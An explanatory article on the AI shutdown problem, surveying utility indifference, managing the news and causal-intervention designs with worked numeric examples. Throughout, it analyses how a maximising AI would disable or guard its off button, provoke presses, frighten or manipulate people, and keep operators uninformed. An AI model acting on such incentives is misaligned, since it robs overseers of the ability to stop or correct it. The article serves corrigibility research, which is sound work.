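# Giving humans causal control over whether an AI shuts down or carries on

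## The shutdown problem and the causal terms needed to state it

The shutdown problem is the unsolved problem in AI safety of how to build an artificial agent that is capable enough to interfere with its own off switch but still leaves the use of the switch to humans. Researchers have worked on it since about 2010, mostly with definitions, small mathematical models and proofs. Some designs borrow from the theory of cause and effect. They score the AI on what happens if humans want to stop it and on what happens if they do not, holding the human decision fixed in each case so that the AI gains nothing by influencing that decision.

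The usual wording comes from Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*. The agent must

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the press, and
3. otherwise pursue its goals competently.

The shutdown problem would be trivial if the agent didn't also have to be competent, since a machine that does nothing never resists shutdown. Thornley adds that competence matters in practice, because if the only agents that shut down reliably are useless, developers may build useful agents that don't.

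In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require an AI to do more than leave its shutdown button alone. The AI should keep the shutdown mechanism working, by repairing a broken button or at least telling the programmers about it. Its successors must also obey the button. A successor is any copy, helper program or new agent that the AI creates and that could carry on after it stops. An AI that never touches the button could still fail the first requirement by ignoring a corroded wire, and the second by starting another program that has no button. Soares and colleagues use the button as a small model of corrigibility, and do not expect anyone to fit a literal one to a machine. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to cooperate with human correction, including shutdown, without manipulating the people who decide.

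"Shut down" is itself hard to define. If an AI is halfway through putting up a building, stopping the cranes at once could endanger people standing under them, but taking the structure apart first would keep parts of the AI running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a definition of safe shutdown, but admit that this is unrealistic.

Thornley argues for a shutdown button because he doubts that anyone can count on building an AI that always does what humans want. Such an AI would need no button, because it would stop whenever they wanted it to. But human preferences are complex, and the engineers who train today's systems have little idea what goes on inside those systems. The AI may therefore end up with a bad objective, and the button has to work even if it does.

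### Why an ordinary maximiser fails

Some notation first. A policy, π, is the AI's complete rule for choosing actions from observations. The task utility, V, is the score for whatever objective the AI has. The expected utility of a policy, E[V | π], is an average: take each possible outcome, multiply its score by its probability under that policy, and add up the results. An ordinary maximiser follows the policy with the highest total. (Talk of what such a system "wants" is shorthand for this. It requires no feelings on the machine's part.)

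Suppose the task is worth 1,000 if the AI finishes it and 0 if the AI shuts down first, and humans will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 0 = 700, while disabling it has an expected value of 1,000. An AI that maximises expected value would therefore disable the button, even if doing so reduced its payoff by any amount less than 300.

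The obvious fix is to reward the AI for shutting down. If that reward is c, leaving the button alone yields 700 + 0.3c, so the AI's choice depends on the size of c. The table uses Thornley's three options (leave, prevent and cause) and assumes for now that interference carries no penalty.

| Action | Probability of a press | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 1,000 | Shutdown pays 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
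| Leave the button alone | 0.3 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Prevent the press | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cause the press | 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The AI blocks the button if it gets no reward for the button being pressed, but with a reward of 2,000 it tries to get the button pressed. This can be harmful. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately do damage to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

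Soares and colleagues use a model in which the AI acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. They prove that for any first action that sets back the task but makes a press less likely, a low enough shutdown payoff makes the action worthwhile for the AI. If the action instead makes a press more likely, a high enough payoff has the same effect.

In the example, suppose interference of either kind takes 50 off the value of the completed task, and let c be the utility the AI receives if it is shut down. Disabling the button then yields 950, which is more than the 700 + 0.3c from leaving it alone whenever c is below about 833. Provoking a press yields 0.1 × 950 + 0.9c, which is better than leaving the button alone once c passes about 1,008. Between those values the AI leaves the button alone, so a rough estimate of the right c is enough. But if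 interference takes off only 5, the safe range shrinks to between 983 and 1,001, and an AI worth worrying about can presumably interfere with little loss. Only a c exactly equal to the value of the task is safe however small that loss is. This is the idea behind utility indifference, the proposal to give the AI exactly as much utility for shutting down as it would lose by doing so.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a casino example to show that this arithmetic isn't specific to machines or buttons. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 wins $55 on average. She should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if her chance of winning it rises to three in four, because her average is then $70. If both outcomes pay $100, she gains nothing from a change in the odds.

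Building an agent that does not maximise expected utility does not avoid the problem either. Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers one state of the button will act to bring that state about; an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference; and a patient agent will make sacrifices early on to influence a later press, with more patient agents willing to sacrifice more. The theorems have conditions, and Thornley treats each one as a place to look for a solution. He reviews them briefly and finds none whose violation would be both clearly acceptable and clearly helpful.

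Soares and colleagues think that simply penalising the AI for deceiving people or blocking the button is the wrong design, because the penalty leaves the original incentive in place. The AI still gains by finding a way to mislead its programmers that the written definition of "deception" does not cover. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if everybody expects the search to fail. They also object to an AI that is merely uncertain about its objective. For example, an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

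### A causal graph of shutdown

In the table a press is the humans' instruction, and it is also just another event that the AI can make more or less likely. To pull these two roles apart one needs a picture of what influences what. In a causal graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second: its value makes a difference to the other's value by a route that passes through nothing else in the graph. The main line for shutdown runs

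AI policy π → what humans see → human wish W → button state P → shutdown → outcome.

W is 1 if a human wants and tries to stop the AI, and 0 otherwise. P is 1 if someone or something presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Two scores, the task utility V and the stop score B, depend on what happens along this line. B is 1 if the button is pressed and the AI shuts down soon after, and 0 otherwise.

The AI's policy also has direct arrows to the outcome, because the AI does its task; to P, because the AI might guard the button or press it; and to shutdown, because the AI might cut the wire or leave a copy running. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, which interferes through W. Or it could respond to a stop request by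 opening a new chat window, which interferes with the shutdown itself without changing W.

Carey and Everitt draw a slightly finer graph, with one AI decision before the human request and another after it. They also keep the decision to obey separate from the shutdown event. An AI may obey and yet fail to stop, for instance because helpers that it created earlier keep running. (Readers who turn to their paper should note that a shutdown request there has the value 0, the reverse of W.)

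### Seeing a value and setting it

Arrows matter because two variables can move together without either causing the other. The standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is the barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so a low reading is good evidence of a storm. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't change the weather. The entry also discusses a test for causation that fits this example: A causes B if B would change under an appropriate manipulation of A.

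Numbers make the gap plain. Let the pressure be low on 20% of days. On those days the needle reads low with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9; on all other days both probabilities are 0.1. (The figures are those of a worked example about bananas and migraines in the *Causal Models* entry.) Suppose someone looks at the barometer and sees a low reading. This is conditioning: keep only the days on which the needle reads low, and ask how many of them are stormy. About 69% of those days have low pressure, so

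Pr(storm | reading = low) = 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65.

Now suppose someone forces the needle to "low" without looking outside. This is an intervention, and Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose notation the field uses, writes it do(reading = low). The forced reading carries no news about the pressure, so the chance of low pressure remains what it was, 20%, and

Pr(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

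Forcing the needle to "high" also gives 0.26, whereas observing it at "high" would have given about 0.12. On the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from air pressure to the needle and fixes the needle's value, leaving every other arrow unchanged. The intervention can then affect what is downstream of the needle, but not the pressure.

The difference matters for decisions. Suppose a person would lose 20 units of utility in a storm and 1 unit by nailing the barometer's needle to "high". If she treats the nailed needle as an ordinary high reading, she expects to lose about 3.4 units in total, against 13 with a low reading, so she nails it. If she treats the nailing as an intervention, she expects to lose 6.2 units with the nail and 5.2 without it, so she leaves the barometer alone.

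An unpressed shutdown button can be evidence that the task has gone well without causing it to go well. In a variant of the earlier example, the task goes well with probability 0.7, for a score of 1,000, and otherwise goes badly, for a score of 0, and humans press the button exactly when it goes badly. Then E[V | P = 0, π], the average score over the cases in which nobody presses, is 1,000, because the task has gone well in all of those cases. But E[V | do(P = 0), π], the average score if the button is stuck in the unpressed position, is 700, because jamming the button doesn't change how often the task goes well.

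One can intervene on W in the same way, which gives two hypothetical cases. In the continue branch, do(W = 0), no human tries to stop the AI, and in the stop branch, do(W = 1), a human does, regardless of what the AI has done or what anyone has seen of it. The rest of the graph works as usual, so a person who tries to press the button may still find it locked away, and the AI may still press it when nobody wants it to. For example, E[V | do(W = 0), π] is the AI's expected task score in the continue branch.

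### What it means for humans alone to determine shutdown

Thornley gives a simple example of an AI whose shutdown depends only on what people want. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, presumably does not know that people can switch it off and has no means of stopping them. If an agent knows about its off switch and can reach it, whether it shuts down also depends on what the agent wants. The aim is to design such agents so that their shutdown still depends only on what people want. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), a forum post by the pseudonymous writer tailcalled, describes the aim as rewarding the AI for a causal connection between what people want and the relevant outcomes, rather than for the outcomes themselves.

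On the graph the idea has two parts. The outcome must change when W changes. In the ideal case,

Pr(shutdown | do(W = 1), π) = 1 and Pr(shutdown | do(W = 0), π) = 0.

An AI that welds the button in place fails this condition because it carries on in both branches. An AI that always shuts itself down also fails.

An AI could pass this test, however, by obeying every stop request while persuading everyone never to make one. It would stop if an intervention set W to 1, but in practice W would never become 1. The other part therefore concerns motive: the AI must have no reason to influence W in either direction. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) names both ideas. A response incentive exists where a change in a variable would change the agent's best decision. An obedient AI will normally have one on W, unless the button cuts its power without its help. An instrumental control incentive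 exists where the agent can affect its own utility by influencing a variable, and the AI should have none on W. Carey and Everitt assess control through behaviour, with formal tests of whether the AI obeys and whether humans ask it to stop when they should.

Requiring that an AI have no reason to influence W is weaker than requiring that it have no effect on W. The causal arrow from what humans see to W has to stay in the real world, since people who could not react to the AI's conduct would have no sensible basis for stopping it. An AI that does its job clumsily and alarms its users into pressing the button has influenced W a great deal but still meets the weaker condition. That condition also permits an AI to leave its users badly informed because it has no reason to inform them.

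## Compensating an AI for shutdown, and why that falls short

Designers can either compensate an AI for being shut down, as utility indifference does, or score it in hypothetical cases where an intervention has already fixed the shutdown decision. Compensation is the older idea, and its failures are the main argument for using interventions instead.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. A clever AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI value an explosion exactly as much as no explosion. If it then turned against people, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because seizing them is an extra step that could go wrong and would gain it nothing.

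Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing how much utility the AI expects from turning against people. Anyone who knew that would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong gets around this with an event X, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives with very high probability if it comes out as 1. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be the AI's average utility over those in which X comes out as 1, and U₀ its average over those in which X comes out as 0. The X = 0 worlds keep their old utility. In the X = 1 worlds,

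new utility = old utility − U₁ + U₀.

Suppose the worlds without an explosion are worth 1,000 to the AI on average, and there are two equally likely worlds with an explosion, worth 0 and 40. Those two average 20, so adding 980 to each raises their average to 1,000. They are then worth 980 and 1,020, and the AI still prefers the better one. Whoever makes this adjustment needs access to the AI's objective but doesn't have to understand it.

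Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for X, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, because its probability stays constant whatever the AI learns. If the AI became certain that X would be 1, U₀ would be an average over impossible worlds, and computing it would mean dividing zero by zero. He is also cautious about AIs that rewrite themselves, which would probably keep the adjustment but might, for example, raise the value of turning against people in worlds where no measurement takes place, since the adjustment doesn't cover those worlds.

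### The correction term of 2015

When people can press the shutdown button at any time, the payment needed to keep an AI indifferent to shutdown changes with the AI's fortunes. Soares and colleagues point out that an AI could start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which would give it a reason to protect its winnings by preventing people from pressing the button. After a heavy loss, it would instead have a reason to get the button pressed and collect a payment set when its prospects were better. They therefore make the payment depend on what the AI has done.

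Let x be the AI's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. Let S be a stop utility, meaning any score that rewards a proper shutdown. (The stop score B is the simplest example.) The AI's overall utility U is then

- V if nobody presses the button, and
- S + f(x) if somebody does,

where f(x) is the correction term. For the AI to be indifferent, the two cases must have the same average:

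E[S | P = 1, x] + f(x) = E[V | P = 0, x].

Moving the first expectation to the other side gives

f(x) = E[V | P = 0, x] − E[S | P = 1, x].

The first part of the compensation is a bonus that replaces what the AI would have earned by carrying on. The second part subtracts what the AI expects to earn from S, so that the AI doesn't gain by being shut down.

This definition isn't circular, even though what the AI earns from S depends on what it does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. By the time of a press, x is in the past and f(x) is a fixed number. Adding the same number to every remaining option doesn't change which is best, so after a press the AI maximises S alone and so shuts down.

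Before the press, let p be the probability that someone will press the button after x. The AI's expected utility is

(1 − p)·E[V | P = 0, x] + p·(E[S | P = 1, x] + f(x)) = E[V | P = 0, x],

because the bracket equals E[V | P = 0, x] by construction. The probability p has dropped out. In the earlier example the finished task was worth 1,000 and humans pressed the button with probability 0.3. Leaving the button alone now scores 1,000, while disabling it at a cost of 5 scores 995. Any cost at all is enough to make the AI leave the button alone, so nobody has to guess the right payment.

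The formula also shows that, until the button is pressed, the AI behaves exactly as a V-maximiser would if it were sure that nobody would ever press it. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) calls this "effective disbelief" and treats it as something designers may want for its own sake. It is a problem with a shutdown button, because an AI that acts as though nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press.

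### No reason to prepare, or to tell anyone

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a building site where the AI is about to write the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose the building is worth 1,000 if the AI writes software that ignores the stop button, and 999 if it makes the extra effort to write software that responds to it. If someone presses the button, cranes that respond stop safely, for an S of 0, while cranes that ignore it keep swinging, for an S of −1,000,000.

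| Software | V if nobody presses | S after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 999 | 0 | 999 | 999 |
| Ignores the button | 1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The AI writes the software that ignores the button. The correction term offsets the million it loses through S, so the one unit it saved is a net gain. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm.

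The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, credits the general objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, who distrust any correction term that subtracts a utility. As Arbital presents Armstrong's proposal, the term, θ, is the most V the AI can expect minus the most S it can expect, so θ changes as the AI's prospects change. If the AI judges the future by today's θ, it disapproves of the different θ it will use later, and its plans are inconsistent over time. If its utility function instead takes those later values into account, anything that ruins its performance after a press raises θ to match, so the AI loses nothing by deleting its own shutdown code. Soares and colleagues report that a newer version of Armstrong's technique, then awaiting publication, avoids the crane problem. But it makes the AI act as if it held false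 beliefs, and so accept bad gambles.

For the same reason, the AI has no incentive to keep the humans informed. Suppose the operators would stop the AI if they knew about a certain fault, and telling them would reduce V by one unit. Telling them raises p, but p no longer affects the AI's score and the lost unit of V does, so the AI keeps quiet. It also won't give up any V to repair a broken shutdown button. Such an AI isn't hostile to its operators, but they can't rely on it to help them decide when to stop it.

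### Managing the news

The score no longer contains p, but the condition P = 0 remains, and the AI can change which cases satisfy it.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. The world is good, worth 10, if the coin lands heads, and bad, worth 0, if it lands tails. An AI that only watches the toss has a score of 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin has landed heads, so E[V | P = 0, x] is 10. This doubles the AI's score even though tails is just as likely as before.

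This is called managing the news. The AI arranges for the button to be pressed when things go badly, so that an unpressed button becomes evidence that things went well. Soares and colleagues take the phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticize evidential decision theory, roughly the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. The nailed barometer in the previous section involves the same mistake.

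The effect grows with the size of the gamble. A lottery ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning 10,000 is worth 10 on average. If the AI has its shutdown button pressed whenever the ticket loses, its score is 10,000, so it would choose the ticket over a guaranteed 5,000 and be shut down 999 times out of 1,000. An AI that can't reach its own button might frighten people into pressing it after every bad outcome. Conversely, if the humans are likely to stop the AI just when it gets something it rates very highly, it has a reason to change those humans.

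A natural repair is to replace the observed case in the payment with an intervention. After a press the AI would get E[V | do(P = 0), x], the average task score with the button stuck in the unpressed position. The arm can't affect that number, which is 5 with or without it. But if the rest of the utility function stays as it was, the AI still gains:

- watching the toss: 5;
- building the arm: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

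The AI keeps its 10 when the coin lands heads, and when it lands tails, pressing the button replaces a result of 0 with compensation of 5. This insures the AI against below-average results without reducing its better ones, as long as it can get the button pressed. With this repair, the lottery ticket with the arm now scores 0.001 × 10,000 + 0.999 × 10 = 19.99, which is far below 10,000 but still about twice the ticket's expected value of 10.

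Soares and colleagues mention counterfactual reasoning as a possible cure for managing the news, but leave a causal version to future work. The crane problem seemed harder to them, because the refund for utility lost in shutdown is central to how the balancing works. Armstrong's original quantum event would have blocked the coin trick, since an AI can't make a quantum measurement agree with a coin, but a button that a person or a mechanical arm can press doesn't block it.

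### The argument returns in 2025

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), retells this history as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps suggesting fixes. Scaling the two utilities to match works briefly, until a setback makes shutdown look better to the AI than carrying on. The next suggestion amounts to building an AI that believes nobody can ever press the button, and so terrifies its user after each setback.

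The thread *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, on the forum LessWrong, reprinted the passage. One commenter wrote that they had needed only a few minutes to find an idea with no apparent faults. After a hint from another researcher, the commenter recognised the idea as Armstrong's indifference plus a known fix for the problem of managing the news.

In the commenter's example, Bob and Alice are walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a device works out the expected travel times to both places from wherever he is. If the bridge is 20 minutes away and the cathedral 30, Bob gets an extra £10 to make up for the delay. He therefore has no reason to press the button or to keep Alice from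 pressing it.

The remedy is for the device to make its calculation when somebody presses the button. A traffic jam lowers what Bob can expect from Tower Bridge, but the device takes the jam into account, so he can't avoid that loss by causing a press. In the coin example, a payment calculated after the coin has landed tails is 0, and the arm leaves the AI's score at 5.

This works only if the calculation includes everything that the press depends on. Suppose Bob learns that a closed road has turned his 20-minute walk to the bridge into a 60-minute one, but the device still calculates with 20 minutes. He can press the button, walk 30 minutes to the cathedral, and collect the extra £10, which leaves him £40 better off. If the arm's movement depends on the coin but the calculation leaves the coin out, the result is the 7.5 case again. Including everything may be hard with an AI that knows more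 than the people who built the device.

The commenter acknowledges the other weakness, which is that Bob won't give up even a second to prepare for Alice pressing the button. He could take a route that passes close to both destinations and adds one minute to his trip, but he won't. By the same reasoning, he would take a route that left him an hour from the cathedral if it saved him a second, since the device would compensate him for the hour.

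The disagreement is partly about what counts as a solution. The commenter claims to have solved the narrow problem of switching an AI from one goal to another without giving it a reason to control the switch. That claim looks right if the device is as well informed as Bob. Soares and colleagues also wanted an AI that would keep itself and its successors open to shutdown, and an AI with Bob's incentives won't do this if it requires giving anything up. Others in the thread objected to the framing because they doubt that expected-utility maximisation describes any real intelligent system well. Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky or Soares would think of a proposal by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that uses do-operations where the older designs use conditional probabilities.

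### Fixing the state of the button

Before turning to interventions, Arbital considers a simpler way to stop the AI from caring about the chance of a press, which is to fix the weights of the two cases in advance. The AI maximises

0.75·E[V | P = 0, x] + 0.25·E[S | P = 1, x],

however likely a press really is. This AI gains nothing by making a press more or less probable, but it can still choose which events go with a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The AI takes control of the button and arranges to press it if and only if the asteroid hits. All the cases with an unpressed button are now free of asteroids, and they carry 75% of the weight, so the AI acts as though it had cut the risk to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, arrange a press if the ticket lost, and act as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

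Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor closed this loophole by intervening on the button in both parts of the score. In its basic form their proposal has the AI choose the policy π that maximises

a·E[S | do(P = 1), π] + (1 − a)·E[V | do(P = 0), π],

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. A button that something has forced up or down tells the AI nothing about asteroids or coins. With the button stuck in the unpressed position, the asteroid still has a 99% chance of hitting, whatever the AI has arranged, and the coin toss is worth 5 with or without the arm. If the arm costs anything to build, the AI won't build it.

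Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* shows how a physical device could produce these interventions. An invisible mechanism rolls a three-sided die. With a very small probability ε it holds the button up, with the same probability it pushes the button down, and otherwise it does nothing and the button works normally. The AI can see the button but not the die. It gets utility from V if the mechanism has held the button up, from S if the mechanism has pushed it down, and none in the ordinary case, even though that case is almost certain. The AI gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because physical force on the button has no effect in the only two cases that give it utility. Once it sees the button's state, it pursues the matching goal. Until then, it has a reason to gather resources and put off important decisions, since it will soon learn which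 goal applies.

Unlike compensation, this score includes the stop utility without a subtracted term that cancels it. In the crane example, S might be 100 if the cranes halt after a press and 0 if they don't, with the weight a set at one half. Obedient software then scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 999 = 549.5, and disobedient software scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The AI now takes the extra trouble, and the weight determines how much trouble it will take. Soares and colleagues note that some limit is desirable, because an AI that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else could waste resources repeatedly checking that it was able to stop. Taylor observes that the design turns back into a variant of utility indifference as the weight approaches 0.

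The idea was originally Olah's, and Taylor's first write-up of it, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, didn't fix the weights. There the AI must make the choice that is best given the probability of a press which that very choice produces. Taylor tests the rule on an AI with these options:

1. shut down at once;
2. press the button and then shut down;
3. make ten paperclips, which leads to a press;
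4. destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

If the button is not pressed, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips. If it is pressed, the first option is worth 10, the second is worth 5, and the others are worth 0.

No single option is stable. If the AI shuts down at once, for instance, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would have done better to make ten paperclips. The only stable choice is to toss a fair coin between those two options. With a 50% chance of a press, each is worth 5, while destroying the button is worth 4.5 and pressing it is worth 2.5, so the AI leaves the button alone, as intended. But it shuts down exactly when nobody wants it to and makes paperclips exactly when a press will follow, so its real utility is always 0. This game is unusually harsh because the AI has to act before it can see the button, but it shows that a score that ignores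 the AI's influence on the button can be far from the utility the AI actually gets.

Fixing *a* in advance avoids the search for a stable choice, but Taylor lists drawbacks. The AI makes bad bets, and it has a motive to stop humans from falling back on other ways of shutting it down. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* suggests that some bad bets are hard to avoid in any design of this kind. It proves that no agent can robustly and coherently meet both a weak indifference condition and a condition requiring sensible choices between actions that make shutdown equally likely.

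Another weakness is the choice of variable. In a later post, *Translation “counterfactual”*, Armstrong objects that a press by a random mechanism is a different event from a press by a human, and the AI can generally expect different rewards after each. People press the button for reasons, and a world where they have a reason to press it may be unlike the average world. Armstrong's alternative leaves the AI's beliefs alone and weakens the link between the button and the AI's goal. If the AI's conduct raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4, the AI responds to only two presses in three, which keeps the overall chance of a switch at 1/2. That may be tolerable for switching between two harmless goals, but a shutdown button that fails a third of the time is a poor safeguard.

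*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, which also arrived at the causal design independently, describes how the resulting AI behaves. The AI ignores a hand moving towards the button and switches off when it sees the button go down. It makes no serious effort to press the button itself, but it won't avoid standing on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

An intervention on P leaves the links after the button intact, so the AI has a reason to maintain the wire from the button to its power supply. It has no reason to keep the button within a person's reach, because in the imagined case the button is pressed whether or not anyone can reach it. A locked cover over the button would therefore change neither half of the score. The cover would matter only if the intervention came one step earlier, on the human wish W.

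## A utility function that rewards the effect of the human decision

In *Stop button* (2021), the pseudonymous forum writer tailcalled moves the intervention one step earlier, from the button to the human who might press it. The formula is

U = Bₛ + V_f.

The subscript s marks a value in the stop branch and f a value in the continue branch. B is the stop score, for which tailcalled suggests allowing the AI about a minute to shut down, and V is the AI's existing task utility, safe or not. With the interventions written out and a weight k on the first term, this becomes the two-branch utility:

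U(π) = k·E[B | do(W = 1), π] + E[V | do(W = 0), π].

The original formula is the case k = 1. The AI scores well if it stops when people want it stopped and gets its task done when they don't. It scores nothing for shutting down in the continue branch or for finishing the task in the stop branch.

Both terms score the same policy. A policy of helping anyone who tries to stop the AI, and otherwise carrying on working, does well in both branches. The AI behaves as though it were permanently unsure whether it ought to stop, with even odds in tailcalled's version, and treated people's wishes as evidence. It therefore has a reason to find out what people want but no reason to change it, because nothing it does within either branch can alter W.

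The AI earns its stop-branch score even if nobody ever tries to stop it, provided that it would have let people stop it if they had tried.

### Setting a wish by fiat

To calculate the two scores, the AI needs a causal model of the world, which *Stop button* compares to a computer program that simulates the world. The program must be modular enough to have a separate variable for "a human wants to press the button". To evaluate the stop branch, the AI runs the simulation and keeps resetting that variable to 1, whatever value the rest of the program would have given it.

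If people already want to stop the AI, setting W to 1 changes nothing. A policy of locking the door on people whom the AI has alarmed should therefore lose stop-branch score just as any other locked door would. (Nate Soares, in the comments, doubted that a trained system would keep reasoning this way once it noticed that its own behaviour affected people's wishes.)

Someone may press the button without wanting the AI to stop, for example by tripping and falling on it or by being forced to press it. Such presses still happen in the continue branch, and the AI treats them as bad luck that lowers V. But in tailcalled's design, the AI can't conclude that people are wrong to want it stopped, because their wish decides whether it should stop.

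### Why the wish is the variable to fix

After an intervention on W, the person still has to reach the button. The locked cover, which did not lower the AI's score in Olah and Taylor's design, therefore lowers it here. So does anything else that keeps a willing person from pressing the button, including that person's death.

Fixing the wish also avoids a problem that Taylor describes in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. Suppose the button is stuck in the unpressed position. People who try to press it and fail may turn to other means of stopping the AI, such as bombs. An AI scored on that case has a reason to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating people psychologically. If 30% of cases end with a bomb and a score of 0, and the rest score 1,000, the AI's expected score is 700, and it would give up as many as 300 points to talk everyone out of the bombing.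 With W set to 0, nobody wants to stop the AI, so there is no bombing to prevent.

That only works if W covers every way of stopping the AI. The definition in *Stop button* mentions only attempts to press the button, and a person who doesn't try to press it might still use a bomb. Reading W as "a human wants and tries to stop the AI by any means" solves this, but makes W harder to define.

Another difference, by tailcalled's account, is that Armstrong's designs use counterfactuals about the AI's values, such as what it would have gained with a different goal, whereas the two-branch utility uses counterfactuals about human behaviour. In Armstrong's approach, the AI's utility function changes when someone presses the button, which tailcalled finds confusing and likely to cause bugs. With the two-branch utility, the function stays the same, and a human reaching for the button changes only the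 AI's beliefs about which branch it is in.

Another approach, counterfactual planning, changes the AI's model of the physical world. In the comments, tailcalled expects the human-centred version to be better at producing an AI that actively helps people stop it, but more vulnerable when real people behave differently from the imagined ones.

What a person wants is much harder to identify than whether a button is pressed. One commenter pointed out that the design is progress only if an AI can recognise "the human wants to press the button" more easily than human wants in general, which the commenter thought plausible but unclear. For the same reason, tailcalled prefers to intervene on simple, concrete behaviour rather than on something as abstract as a person's values, and says that the imagined attempts should resemble what people would really do. Otherwise the AI might learn to respond only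 to an odd, specific way of asking.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 1,000 if the AI carries on and 0 if it shuts down. Suppose also that the button is pressed by accident 1% of the time, and that a human who wants to press it succeeds 95% of the time. The AI can leave the button alone, disable it, press it, guard it against accidents while making it easier for people to reach, or try to frighten people into pressing it.

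| Policy | B in the stop branch | V in the continue branch | U if k = 1 | U if k = 1,000 | U if k = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.95 | 990 | 990.95 | 1,940 | 48,490 |
| Disable it | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Press it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Guard it and help people reach it | 0.99 | 999 | 999.99 | 1,989 | 50,499 |
| Frighten people | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain | no gain |

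Leaving the button alone beats disabling it if

0.95k + 990 > 1,000, which means k > 10/0.95 ≈ 10.5.

It beats pressing the button if

0.95k + 990 > k, which means k < 990/0.05 = 19,800.

So the AI prefers leaving the button alone to both kinds of interference for any k between about 10.5 and 19,800. Below that range, the AI would disable the button to avoid losing 10 units to accidental presses, because the stop branch has too little weight to offset that gain. Above it, the AI would press the button itself, because 5% of attempts otherwise fail and, with k that large, preventing those failures is worth more to the AI than the whole task.

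With k = 1 the design fails, because the AI gains 10 units in the continue branch by disabling the button and loses only 0.95 in the stop branch. In the comments, tailcalled argued that the AI would have little reason to cut the wires, because no human is going to press the button in the continue branch and accidents are rare. The incentive is only 1% of the task's value, but it outweighs the entire stop branch, which is worth at most one unit in the unweighted sum. The original formula works if V runs from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1,000. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.95 + 0.99 = 1.94, against 1 for either disabling or pressing it.

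Guarding the button improves both columns, so it beats leaving the button alone for any positive k. It beats disabling the button if k is above 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and beats pressing it if k is below 999/0.01 = 99,900. The safe range is much wider because with fewer accidents there is less to gain from disabling the button, and with fewer failed attempts there is less to gain from pressing it. At k = 1, however, guarding still loses to disabling by 0.01 units.

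Unlike utility indifference, the design gives the AI a reason to give up some of V to improve its button. With k = 1,000, raising the success rate from 95% to 99% is worth 40 units to the AI, so it would add a ramp, a spare key or a second button if that brought the improvement and reduced V by less than 40. If people can't reach the button at all and the AI can't restore their access, it scores at most 1,000 by carrying on. If k is above 1,000, it scores higher by pressing the button itself. *Stop button* mentions this possibility and describes it as fairly safe behaviour.

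The AI gains nothing by frightening people, because the weights of the two branches don't depend on how people feel. In the stop branch, somebody was going to try to stop the AI anyway, and in the continue branch, nobody tries however alarming it becomes. If frightening people takes any effort, the AI is better off not doing it. The same is true of reassuring people so that they don't press the button.

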